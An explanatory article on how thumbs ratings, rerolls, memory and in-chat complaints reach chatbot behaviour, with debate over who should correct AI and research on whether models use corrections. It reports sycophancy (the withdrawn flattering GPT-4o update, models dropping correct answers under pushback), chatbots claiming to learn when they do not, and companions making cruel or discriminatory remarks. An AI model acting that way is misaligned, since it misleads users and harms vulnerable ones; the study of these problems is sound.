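# Relying on users to correct an AI through in-chat feedback

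## How a user's complaint can reach a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots that run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of their answers are false, rude or harmful, and the companies rely partly on users to catch them. A user who dislikes an answer can press a thumbs-down button, ask for another answer, or write back that it was wrong. The makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, ask for this help more openly. The company behind Replika, for example, tells users that rating messages is the easiest way to "teach" their companion.

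"Teaching" a chatbot can mean several quite different processes. A complaint may change only the next few lines of the chat, or it may, months later, affect a model that millions of strangers use, while the person who complained notices nothing. The result depends on which channel the user picked and what the company does with the data, and users can tell very little about either from a thumb icon.

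### What a user can press, write or change

The most familiar channel is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a form of explicit feedback in which the user deliberately rates a response. Many products also let the user add detail. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user who clicks "Bad response" can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and write a comment. In Replika, users can press and hold a message to mark it as love, offensive, funny or meaningless. Replika also occasionally interrupts to ask whether the conversation makes the user feel better, the same or worse. OpenAI sometimes shows two answers side by side and records which one the user prefers.

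Other channels act on the conversation itself. With a reroll, the user asks the model for a new answer to the same message. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a university help page, lists three versions of the button: "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A plain retry can give a different answer because the model picks its words with some randomness. Some character-chat apps, such as Caveduck, let users rewrite or delete the character's reply. Users of any chatbot can also try in-chat correction, which means objecting in words, whether by instruction, argument or scolding.

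A user can also change what the app stores. Custom instructions are standing directions about how the chatbot should respond, and saved memories are notes about the user that carry over from one chat to the next. Finally, a user can send a report to the company. With OpenAI, the user does this by pressing thumbs down, selecting an issue and choosing "Safety or Legal concern".

Users give implicit feedback without meaning to. A company can infer a user's judgement of the chatbot when the user rephrases a question, thanks the chatbot or leaves in the middle of a chat.

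### Four places a complaint can land

| Where it lands | Whose experience changes | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the current conversation | The complaining user, in that chat | The next reply | Until the chat ends, or sooner in a very long one |
| Stored memory or settings | The complaining user, across chats | Usually the next chat | Until someone deletes the entry or the app revises it |
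| Training data of a later model | Everyone who uses that model | Often weeks or months | As long as the company runs the model, and perhaps its successors |
| Dashboard or human reviewer | Nobody, unless staff act; then everyone the fix covers | Hours to months | Until the company changes it again |

A language model produces each reply from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the messages so far, and any stored notes the app has added. A user's complaint becomes part of this text, so it can change the next reply. A new chat starts without it. In a very long chat, the complaint may drop out of the text before the chat ends, because a model can process only a limited amount at once.

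A complaint made in a chat does not change the underlying model. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly, again and again, over millions of sentences, and the finished model then uses them to generate text. The model does not change its weights when it produces a reply. Riemer and Peter's *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’* (2025) points out that changing them takes a separate round of training, which is expensive. The separation is also practical because many people share one set of weights. If a single angry message could rewrite them, it would change everybody's chatbot before anyone had tested the result.

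Riemer and Peter add that chatbots often confidently tell users that they do learn. A reply that apologises and promises to do better adds text to the conversation but is not evidence of any lasting change.

A model's weights can stay fixed during a chat but change soon afterwards. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trains its Composer model on real users' interactions, and its *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Even there, the change comes from a training run on many people's interactions, and one user's objection does not directly change the weights. ChatGPT has changed more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year.

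Stored memory makes a complaint last longer without changing the model's weights. Riemer and Peter explain that the app keeps facts about the user in a separate database and inserts them into the prompt, where the user does not see them. A correction can therefore carry over between one user's chats without affecting anyone else's. How long it lasts depends on the kind of memory. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates them.

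OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes references to a fact rarer but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a user who wants a wrong note gone may have to delete the memory, the original chat and any file that repeats it. Memories may also affect training, because OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models on personal accounts with the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on.

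Staff can see users' complaints as counts on a dashboard. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In its own tests, Replika found that weak models tended to draw more "meaningless" flags and strong ones fewer "offensive" flags. A thumbs-down in such a test works like a vote on which version to ship. It can also help staff spot a fault, which they can address faster than by retraining the model. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then took about a day to restore the earlier model. Replika's staff can write scripted replies for a topic that is causing trouble. How quickly a complaint leads to such a fix depends on staff noticing the problem, and a single thumbs-down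 is unlikely to alert them.

### How ratings change the weights

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The company starts with a model that can already continue a piece of text and trains it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare answers to the same message and mark the better one. Nobody could judge every answer that the later stages generate, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. In the usual design, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when they are one point apart.

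Then the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI describes a similar process for ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the resulting model.

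The comparisons in the standard account come from annotators, whom a company pays to rate answers to strangers' messages under written guidelines. Users decide when to rate, follow no guidelines, usually see one answer instead of two, and have a personal stake in it. That stake is partly an advantage, since users know whether the code ran or the joke hurt, while annotators can only guess. It also causes errors, because people upvote replies that agree with them, as Replika acknowledges, and this can push a model towards likability over accuracy.

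A thumbs-up or thumbs-down without a comment also contains much less information than a reviewer's feedback. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google's paid reviewers assess whether a response was low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. A thumbs-down marks a response as bad but doesn't show what a better one would be.

### One insult, followed through every channel

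Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot "I'm not good enough", and the chatbot replies that this is true and everyone can see it. Replika has warned that its model may occasionally take that sentence at face value and agree with it.

The user replies that the insult was cruel and must never happen again. The complaint is now part of the conversation, so the model generates its next reply from both the insult and the complaint. That reply is a grudging half-apology, so the user rerolls it. The app sends the same text to the same weights, and random sampling happens to produce a warmer reply. Neither the complaint nor the reroll has changed the weights, so if the insult had a one-in-fifty chance of appearing, it has the same chance in a fresh chat tomorrow.

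The app may also record the reroll. When Replika announced plans for a regenerate option, it expected to learn about the quality of replies from its use and to apply this in further training. But in this example the reroll counts against the half-apology, while the insult remains earlier in the conversation and can influence later replies. In an app like Caveduck, the user could edit or delete the insult. Caveduck tells users that "the AI will learn from these edits"; within a chat, that can happen without any training, because later replies build on the edited text.

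Next the user presses thumbs down on the insult and labels it offensive. Replika says in its *Privacy Policy* that it immediately anonymises user feedback and small portions of messages, then uses them to train its own safety algorithms, improve the chatbot's performance and prevent inappropriate outputs. Once the vote is anonymous, it cannot adjust this user's companion. The companion can adapt to the user only through data that the company still ties to the account, such as stored messages and preferences. Replika blurs this distinction between general training and personal adaptation in its help pages. It recommends that users whose companion feels different after an update chat and react more, so that the companion "learns from you again".

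Replika uses outside companies' models to generate replies, and its contracts forbid those companies to train on the conversations. If one of those models generated the insult, the company that supplies it can't use the thumbs-down to retrain it. Replika could still tighten its filters, change the instructions it gives the model or switch to another supplier.

A user who wants a rule to last beyond the evening will probably do better to save it as a stored note, such as "don't agree with me when I run myself down", if the app allows it. According to Vodafone's guide to Replika, the app keeps memories for as long as the account exists, and users can edit or delete the facts it has stored. The user can also tap the insult, choose "Report a problem" and add a comment, for which Replika suggests "hostile message" as an example. The report goes to Replika's team. A side-by-side choice is the only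 channel that users can't use whenever they want, because the company decides when to offer it.

Meanwhile, another person who types the same sentence that night runs the same risk of the same insult.

### What the companies do with a rating

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the conversation along with the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. When a user on one of Anthropic's consumer plans rates a response, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback for research and training, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* The stored copy excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has pasted it into the chat.

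Google's terms are broader in one respect. When a Gemini user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, Google does not train on their future chats. But if the user then submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with uploaded files and any content from connected apps included in those chats. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. Replika describes a smaller transfer, the "small portions" of messages mentioned above, but Vodafone's guide warns that Replika users cannot stop the company from using their chats to improve the chatbot.

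Pressing the feedback button is, in effect, also consent to share the conversation. Users whose chatbot has just mishandled a private matter have the most reason to press it, but they also have the most private information to hand over. There is a real chance that a person will read it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported in September that contractors on an OpenAI programme called Project Lily review real ChatGPT conversations, and that memory summaries can supply context about a person even without a username.

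OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations unless the customer opts in. At Anthropic, rating a chat can count as opting in, which allows the company to train on that chat. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation. For customers who build on its models directly, OpenAI hides the thumbs-down button until the account owner enables it. Clicking the button can then share the conversation up to that point, including files.

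Users are unlikely to learn what came of their feedback. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Replika all explain how to send a rating, but none promises in those instructions to report back. To protect privacy, Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account, so by the time someone acts on a complaint, the company may no longer know whom to tell.

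## Three views of who should do the correcting

The user who flagged the cruel reply gave the company something useful and will probably never learn what came of it. People disagree about whether this is reasonable. Some researchers want users to have a larger role in correction, since users know what they want from a chatbot. OpenAI treats users' reports as evidence that the developer must interpret. Other scholars, and at least one regulator, think that fixing harmful behaviour is the developer's job and that relying on users shifts both the burden and the blame onto them.

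Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. OpenAI argued, within a few days, both for more user control and for its own duty to interpret feedback. Researchers who want users to do more of the correcting also give one of the clearest warnings about leaving it to them.

### The case for letting users steer

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that RLHF's reliance on annotators works only if annotators want roughly what users want. This becomes less likely as a chatbot spreads to people with very different goals and values, and Meta, where Han and colleagues work, has a chatbot with such an audience. An annotator who follows the guidelines faithfully judges how well an answer fits the researchers' idea of a good answer, which may differ from what the user wanted. For instance, someone who complains of a bad day may want sympathy, while the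 guidelines reward practical tips.

Meta's alternative is to learn from the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a heart is only a stand-in for satisfaction. An annotator's rating is also a stand-in, but the heart comes from the person who needed the answer.

Even this gives users little control, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, because users supply the data and engineers decide what to do with it. Fan and colleagues studied people who tried to stop companion chatbots from making discriminatory remarks. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to act in line with human values. In user-driven alignment, people identify, challenge and try to correct harmful output during ordinary use, and they choose which remarks to object to and how. The underlying value is agency, which Fan and colleagues define as how far people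 can make decisions and take actions that fit their own values. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day, perhaps as a friend or partner, has a fairly strong claim to a say in how it behaves.

Fan and colleagues also think that general rules miss local values. Developers often aim for a model that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", which can clash with what a particular community, such as comedians, expects. One interviewee would rewrite a companion's character when its remarks became uncomfortable, perhaps into a gentleman or an independent woman. But when the same person wanted to chat with a "playboy" character, they found some prejudice fitting and even interesting. A developer who applied a single rule to all characters would get one of these cases wrong.

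Users may also notice problems that experts miss. Some harms appear only in particular settings, or look harmful only to the people they affect, so an outside auditor may never think to test for them. Fan and colleagues build on earlier research in which ordinary users uncovered such problems in other algorithms. They add that users who find a fault in a chatbot can try to repair it on the spot.

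There is also a practical case for relying on users. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) describe user feedback as cheap, easy to collect at scale and potentially more representative than annotators' ratings. Audits and formal risk assessments take too much time and money to run continuously, whereas people use the product all day. Frik and colleagues add that people who can give feedback may trust the product more.

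In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after it withdrew its flattering update, OpenAI pointed out that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It promised users more control, including real-time feedback that would directly influence their chats, "to the extent that it is safe and feasible".

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI later gave a more political reason for deferring to users. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument should also persuade people who distrust large companies.

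### The case for treating feedback as evidence

A user can correctly notice that something is wrong with a response but be mistaken about the cause. OpenAI took a similar view of ratings in its longer account of the GPT-4o episode, writing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users tend to favor responses that agree with them.

Before OpenAI launched the new model, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later decided that this had been the wrong call. It concluded that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

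The developer is better placed for that job for several reasons. Someone whose business plan gets a glowing review can't tell whether the model praises every plan, but the developer can test it on bad ones. Users also rate an answer on the spot, whereas the effects of flattery may take weeks to show. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. And a user rating one reply has no reason to think about other people's chats, while the developer has to find one set of weights that serves all users.

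Interpreting feedback can mean overruling it. After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, based on testers' judgement if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It still wanted to hear from users, because its own tests could not anticipate everything and real use helps to reveal subtle changes in tone or style. Under this arrangement, users help to find the problem, and the company diagnoses it and decides what to do.

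### The case for making it the developer's job

That leaves one company to choose what to ask users, read the answers in private and decide what to change. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) object to this arrangement in *Constraining Participation*. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and then analysed what the design of the feedback features requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows.

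The design requires people to chat with the model before they can give feedback, which excludes those who never use ChatGPT but are affected by it. It encourages quick ratings; 76 per cent of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, and 29 per cent had written a comment. It discourages discussion because each person responds alone, and users could not change their feedback once they had sent it. Of the respondents who had written comments, about 11 per cent had heard back from OpenAI.

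The design lets users comment on social and ethical matters, but this was the least common of the reasons the survey listed for writing a comment. Most people wanted to improve the product's performance. Cooper and Zafiroglu think users learned to see their role this way from the interface. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI specifically asked for reports of harms and new risks, and it ran a competition with a free-form questionnaire and $500 in credits for the winners. The main channel then narrowed to text boxes attached to individual replies, and later to buttons and preset categories. In their view, OpenAI set out to collect varied, substantial comments but ended up collecting feedback that its training process could easily use.

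The survey can't fully establish this. It relied on early adopters' own reports, its sample did not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, and respondents may have cared more about wrong answers than about ethics. But the main argument doesn't depend on the percentages. No one can use a button under a single answer to say that a school should not be using the chatbot at all. Cooper and Zafiroglu therefore see little point in recruiting a larger or more diverse crowd to press the same buttons. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 critique of public participation in town planning, and they want companies to hold a lasting dialogue with affected groups about what these systems are for. They give OpenAI and Anthropic some credit for experiments in which members of the public deliberate about rules for models. But even those experiments mostly concern the model's output and leave the companies in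 charge of everything that comes before it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu want the public to have more power. Other critics are more concerned that users already have too much work. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, use the term "responsibilization" for treating people as free choosers and then holding them responsible for results they had little power over. In a companion app, the company chooses the model, the memory system, the filters and the date of the next update. It may also encourage emotional attachment, which keeps people subscribing. When the companion says something vile or changes overnight, the user has to cope, and outsiders often blame the user for becoming attached. Eom and colleagues conclude that those with less control bear more of the responsibility.

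Some of the 20 companion users Eom and colleagues interviewed said that staff had blamed them quite directly, suggesting that they must have prompted the behaviour they were reporting. Eom and colleagues propose sharing responsibility in proportion to control, which would leave users with some of it and the company with most. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, goes further and concludes that responsibility for appropriate behaviour "rests squarely on the developers".

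Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has made a version of this view a design principle. Its *Safety by Design* states that the burden of safety "should never fall solely upon the user", and that companies should look for likely harms before release instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Julie Inman Grant, who heads the regulator, compares this with car safety. Drivers now take seatbelts and airbags for granted, but it took a campaign to get seatbelts into every car. Drivers can also report faulty brakes, but a manufacturer should not rely on those reports to get its brakes working.

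The word "solely" still allows users a role. eSafety also asks companies to give people tools for managing their own safety, to tell them what happened to their reports and to offer an appeal. Companies usually don't respond to a thumbs-down, which by that standard is a fault in the service.

Fan and colleagues share much of this worry, although they want users to have more control. They warn that relying on users to correct bias may let platforms and developers evade their own obligations. The work would also fall unevenly, since people with technical knowledge or emotional energy to spare are more likely to take it on, and those with less could be worse served. Fan and colleagues therefore insist that users' involvement be voluntary and suggest that companies combine it with expert oversight. They add that some systems may need so much repair that it would make more sense to limit or withdraw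 them than to ask anyone to fix them.

### Taste, truth and safety

The disagreement shrinks considerably once it is clear what needs correcting. Some complaints are about taste, such as tone, length or the style of a role-play. A user who finds a chatbot too cheerful is the best judge of that, and making it less cheerful in that user's chats harms nobody else. It would be odd to call this correction an unfair burden on the user or to ask the developer to investigate.

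Truth is different, because disliking an answer does not make it false, and people often ask a chatbot about things they cannot check. With safety, the user may want the harmful answer, or the harm may fall on someone else.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that a model may adjust its tone and style to hints in the conversation. A user can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, because the company does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". Neither users nor outside developers can override the hard safety rules. A model should therefore generally write a savage roast if a user asks for one, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help make a bomb. For products such as ChatGPT, *Model Spec* (2025) adds that personalisation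 should never override anything ranked above the level of tone and style. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but it still sets firm boundaries of its own.

A rating is much cruder than the instructions these rules deal with. Unless the user adds a comment, a thumbs-down for rambling looks the same as one for an unwelcome truth. Han and colleagues at Meta met a version of this problem, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right. They argue strongly for learning from users, but they did not let users' reactions settle what is safe. They therefore trained one reward model on users' hearts and separate ones for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements.

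Feedback forms are also better suited to complaints about quality than to reports of more serious problems. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on them. Where the forms offered preset complaints, the options always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. In a small test with 13 eBay users, people readily used the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful answer, but some of those asked to imagine a more serious problem instead looked for a way to report it or contact support.

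The distinction isn't always clear, and the companion app's insult is a borderline case. "Yes, and everyone can see it" could be a good line from a sarcastic character in a game that the user set up. The same words could do real harm to someone who typed "I'm not good enough" in earnest. Fan and colleagues would want that person to be able to say where the line falls. OpenAI would treat the complaint as a sign of a possible fault and investigate how far it extends. Eom and colleagues would ask why the company released a companion that could say this to a distressed person, and why that person has to deal with it.

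### The four questions that divide them

The case for user control depends heavily on whether correcting a chatbot within the chat works. Users have real influence over a companion chatbot if it drops its sexist remarks after a firm objection and doesn't return to them. But if the remarks come back the next evening, users have mainly taken on the chore of repeating the correction.

A developer that treats complaints as evidence needs enough of them, from a wide enough range of people, with enough detail to act on. It can use good judgement to make up for some gaps, but it can't do much about a harm that nobody reports.

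A model trained on user feedback might learn to win approval by flattering or manipulating users, and then collecting more ratings would make the problem worse. Meta and OpenAI both hope to limit this by combining users' ratings with other signals. If they succeed, the ratings may well do more good than harm.

Whether the burden is fair is partly a question of values, so favorable answers to the other three questions would not settle it. Even if every report led to a fix, somebody would have to read the insult before reporting it. A person who enjoys shaping a companion may not mind that, but someone who opened the app for comfort on a bad night never agreed to test it. How strongly this counts against the company depends on how hard the work is on people and whether the developer could have caught the problem first.

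## Whether scolding, rerolling and correcting work within a chat

A chatbot that offends someone will often apologise when told so, and its next reply may well be better, but the user has to guess whether the improvement will last until the next day. People who use companion apps have more reason than most to find out, because they return to the same character night after night.

### What companion users tried

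Fan and colleagues collected 77 complaints about discriminatory remarks by AI companions from seven social media platforms. Misogyny was the most common subject (48 posts), followed by bias against LGBTQ+ people (30). They then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and had tried to correct their companions. All 20 had used these apps for at least five hours a week for more than six months. During the interview, each went back to the offending companion and tried to correct it while thinking aloud.

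The interviewees saw their companions in three ways, and most held more than one of these views. Seventeen saw a machine whose remarks came from its training data, faulty design or the developers' own biases. All 20 saw a baby that bad users could corrupt and patient users could bring up properly. Eleven saw a cosplayer who voiced a role's prejudices without meaning them. One of these 11 had been chatting with a figure from Chinese history and wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality. Each view suggests a different remedy: pressing a button to correct the machine, reasoning with the baby, or rewriting the cosplayer's role.

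| Strategy | Interviewees who used it | How it went, by their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking (erasing part of the chat), rerolling or rewriting a reply | 11 | The remarks tended to come back |
| Giving low ratings | 9 | One rating may do little, several may help |
| Reasoning and preaching | 11 | Seemed to last longer, with patience |
| Gentle persuasion | 6 | Seemed to last longer |
| Expressing anger | 7 | Sometimes worked, at a cost to the user |
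| Changing the character's settings | 8 | Fewer offensive remarks, though old chats could still have an influence |
| Stepping out of character | At least 4 | Quick apologies, then the same prejudice |

Stepping out of character is a habit from online role-play. The user marks a message "OOC" to show they are speaking as themselves, asks for the remarks to stop, and then returns to the story. AI companions often apologised at once, also out of character. One user pointed out that this didn't change the character's underlying bias.

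The effect of backtracking was also temporary, so much so that one interviewee expected to give up on the companion one day out of exhaustion. Backtracking could be emotionally hard as well, because erasing an unwanted remark could mean erasing happy memories too. Another interviewee asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget several months together because of something he said in anger.

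Teaching was the best-regarded method. One user said its effects usually lasted a long time if users taught slowly, as with a child. But two others argued with their companions for hours without success, and Fan and colleagues report that both suffered significant psychological harm. One of the two had called the companion a male chauvinist and told it not to look down on people, and ended up mentally and physically exhausted. A third user lost their temper and got the change they wanted, but still felt indignant. Many of these users were attached to their companions. To one, a discriminatory remark from an "AI boyfriend" felt like betrayal by a friend. Another felt deeply hurt despite knowing that an algorithm had produced the words.

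These results are all self-reported, and Fan and colleagues stress that they cover only how well the strategies seemed to work in the short term. The interviewees were also unusually persistent, since someone who deleted the app after the first insult would not have qualified. Rare events also make it hard to judge whether a strategy worked. If a companion produces an insult in one of every fifty replies on average, there is a 36 per cent chance that the next fifty will contain none, even if the user does nothing. A strategy tried just before such a run would appear to have worked even if it had no effect.

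One interviewee ran something close to a controlled test. They had treated a companion gently for a long time, and they estimated that its opening description had gone from making up 80 per cent of its personality to 20, with their conversation supplying the rest. When they opened the same companion from a new account, it made discriminatory remarks again. That would be expected if the gentleness came from the months of courteous chat, which a new account lacks.

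### The arithmetic of a reroll

A reroll draws a new answer without changing the model. If each answer has a 30 per cent chance of being unwanted, the chance that the original answer and two rerolls are all unwanted is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, so a user willing to reroll twice will nearly always get an acceptable answer. Because the model is unchanged, the first answer in the next chat still has a 30 per cent chance of being unwanted.

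The reroll button is much less useful when the unwanted answer is the model's usual one. If each draw has a 0.95 probability of producing that answer, all three fail 86 per cent of the time. A user doesn't know this probability, but can estimate it from the failures. If 0.3 and 0.95 seemed equally likely at first, then after three bad answers in a row there is about a 97 per cent chance that the probability is 0.95, so further rerolls are unlikely to help.

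Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 trivia errors that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had not corrected when asked once to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn of the conversation, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the simulated user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the wording. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer can't supply it, but a person complaining about behaviour usually knows what they want instead, and would do better to say so than to keep rerolling.

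Typing "try again" is also weaker than a true reroll, because the old answer stays in the chat. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the old answer's influence in about 760,000 short replays, using moral questions and eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For questions on which a model's answers varied from draw to draw, they planted its less usual answer in the chat and asked again. The model switched back only about half as often as it would have in a fresh draw, and about 40 per cent as often when the planted answer came with a written rationale.

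### Whether models use a correct complaint

Unlike a reroll, a complaint can give the model information about what was wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that information helps by giving models a far better critic than most users could be. When a model got a problem wrong, a second model, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The nine sets of tasks included competition mathematics, trivia and graduate-level science.

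Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent short of that score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 was still making at the end on four of the task sets. It attributed between 62.8 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the tasks and the version of Claude, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with the classifications 96 per cent of the time.

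Nobody has a full explanation. The models were not simply overconfident, and they did no worse on familiar topics than on obscure ones. Forcing them to avoid answers they had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap. More detailed feedback made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3 per cent of the AIME problems when the critic explained its mistakes, 26.7 percentage points more than when the critic said only that the answer was wrong, which is all a user says by typing "no, that's wrong".

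Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the best models have since improved a great deal. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing short texts under rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft the program listed every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent. Qwen3.7 Plus, a commercial system, succeeded in 69.0 per cent, and the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4 per cent. Depending on the type of rule, between 79 and 90 per cent of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft.

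A leading model will now carry out a precise, checkable correction almost every time, but many weaker models will not, and people who use a companion app may not know which kind they are talking to. Their complaints are also vaguer than a request for a specific word count.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve replies that had drawn complaints in real conversations, sometimes showing them the complaint and sometimes not. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. Seeing the complaint helped both models, especially the smaller one, but Gemini fixed most of the problems when simply asked to improve the reply.

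These percentages are rough. They rely on another AI model's ratings of whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations those ratings agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dropped complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, which left about half of the total. Objections to a companion's manner could easily be among the complaints they dropped.

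In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which 15 models received a task either all at once or piece by piece over several messages. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the task came in pieces. They concluded that a model that takes a wrong turn in a conversation does not recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops, but attribute this to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean rather than to a lack of ability.

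Newer models' scores still drop in this test, though some drop less. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured average losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. To check whether the models' own earlier replies were partly responsible, they replayed the same user messages but replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a pass or fail result, about half of the failed conversations now succeeded, and about 15 per cent of the successful ones failed. The average gain over all tasks was small, at 0.027, and one of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse.

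A bad reply can therefore keep doing damage while it stays in the chat, even if the user has objected to it. This gives backtracking an advantage over scolding, which leaves the offending remark in place and adds an argument about it. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees similarly noticed that a companion that had made discriminatory remarks in earlier chats might repeat or mimic them, even after the user had changed its settings. The comparison is loose, since Li and colleagues tested tasks such as code and database queries, not conversations with offensive remarks. Erasing text can also remove something useful, as the conversations that got worse suggest.

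### When the user is wrong

In all the tests above, the critic was right or at least had a point. A model that gave in to every objection would do well in many of these tests, but it would also drop correct answers whenever a user doubted them. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Training on human approval is one of its causes.

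Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects of the same objection. After every answer, right or wrong, the simulated user wrote that it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Call the share of answers that were right at first *a*, the chance that the objection turns a wrong answer into a right one *c*, and the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one *k*. The change in accuracy is then

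(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and the objection helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). On general-knowledge questions with four options, the small open model Qwen3-4B was right 66 per cent of the time. The objection repaired 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 13.6 per cent of its right ones. That is a gain of 14.7 points and a loss of 9.0, or 5.7 points to the good. The break-even point at those rates is 76 per cent, so a model that was right more often than that would have lost accuracy from the same question.

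The gain depended on giving the model room to work through the problem again. When Lee limited its reply to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the objection corrected only 12.3 per cent of wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two other small models did much worse under pressure, abandoning about 42 per cent of their right answers and correcting only about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, objecting to those models raises accuracy only on questions they get right less than about a quarter of the time.

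Larger current models are firmer about facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The user then pushed a particular answer three times in each conversation. The models ended up endorsing that answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about plain facts, where it was always false, and in 29.7 per cent of those about logic puzzles whose answers took many clues to check. They endorsed what the user wanted in 77.0 per cent of conversations about personal choices, where there was no correct answer and no trained rule against agreeing.

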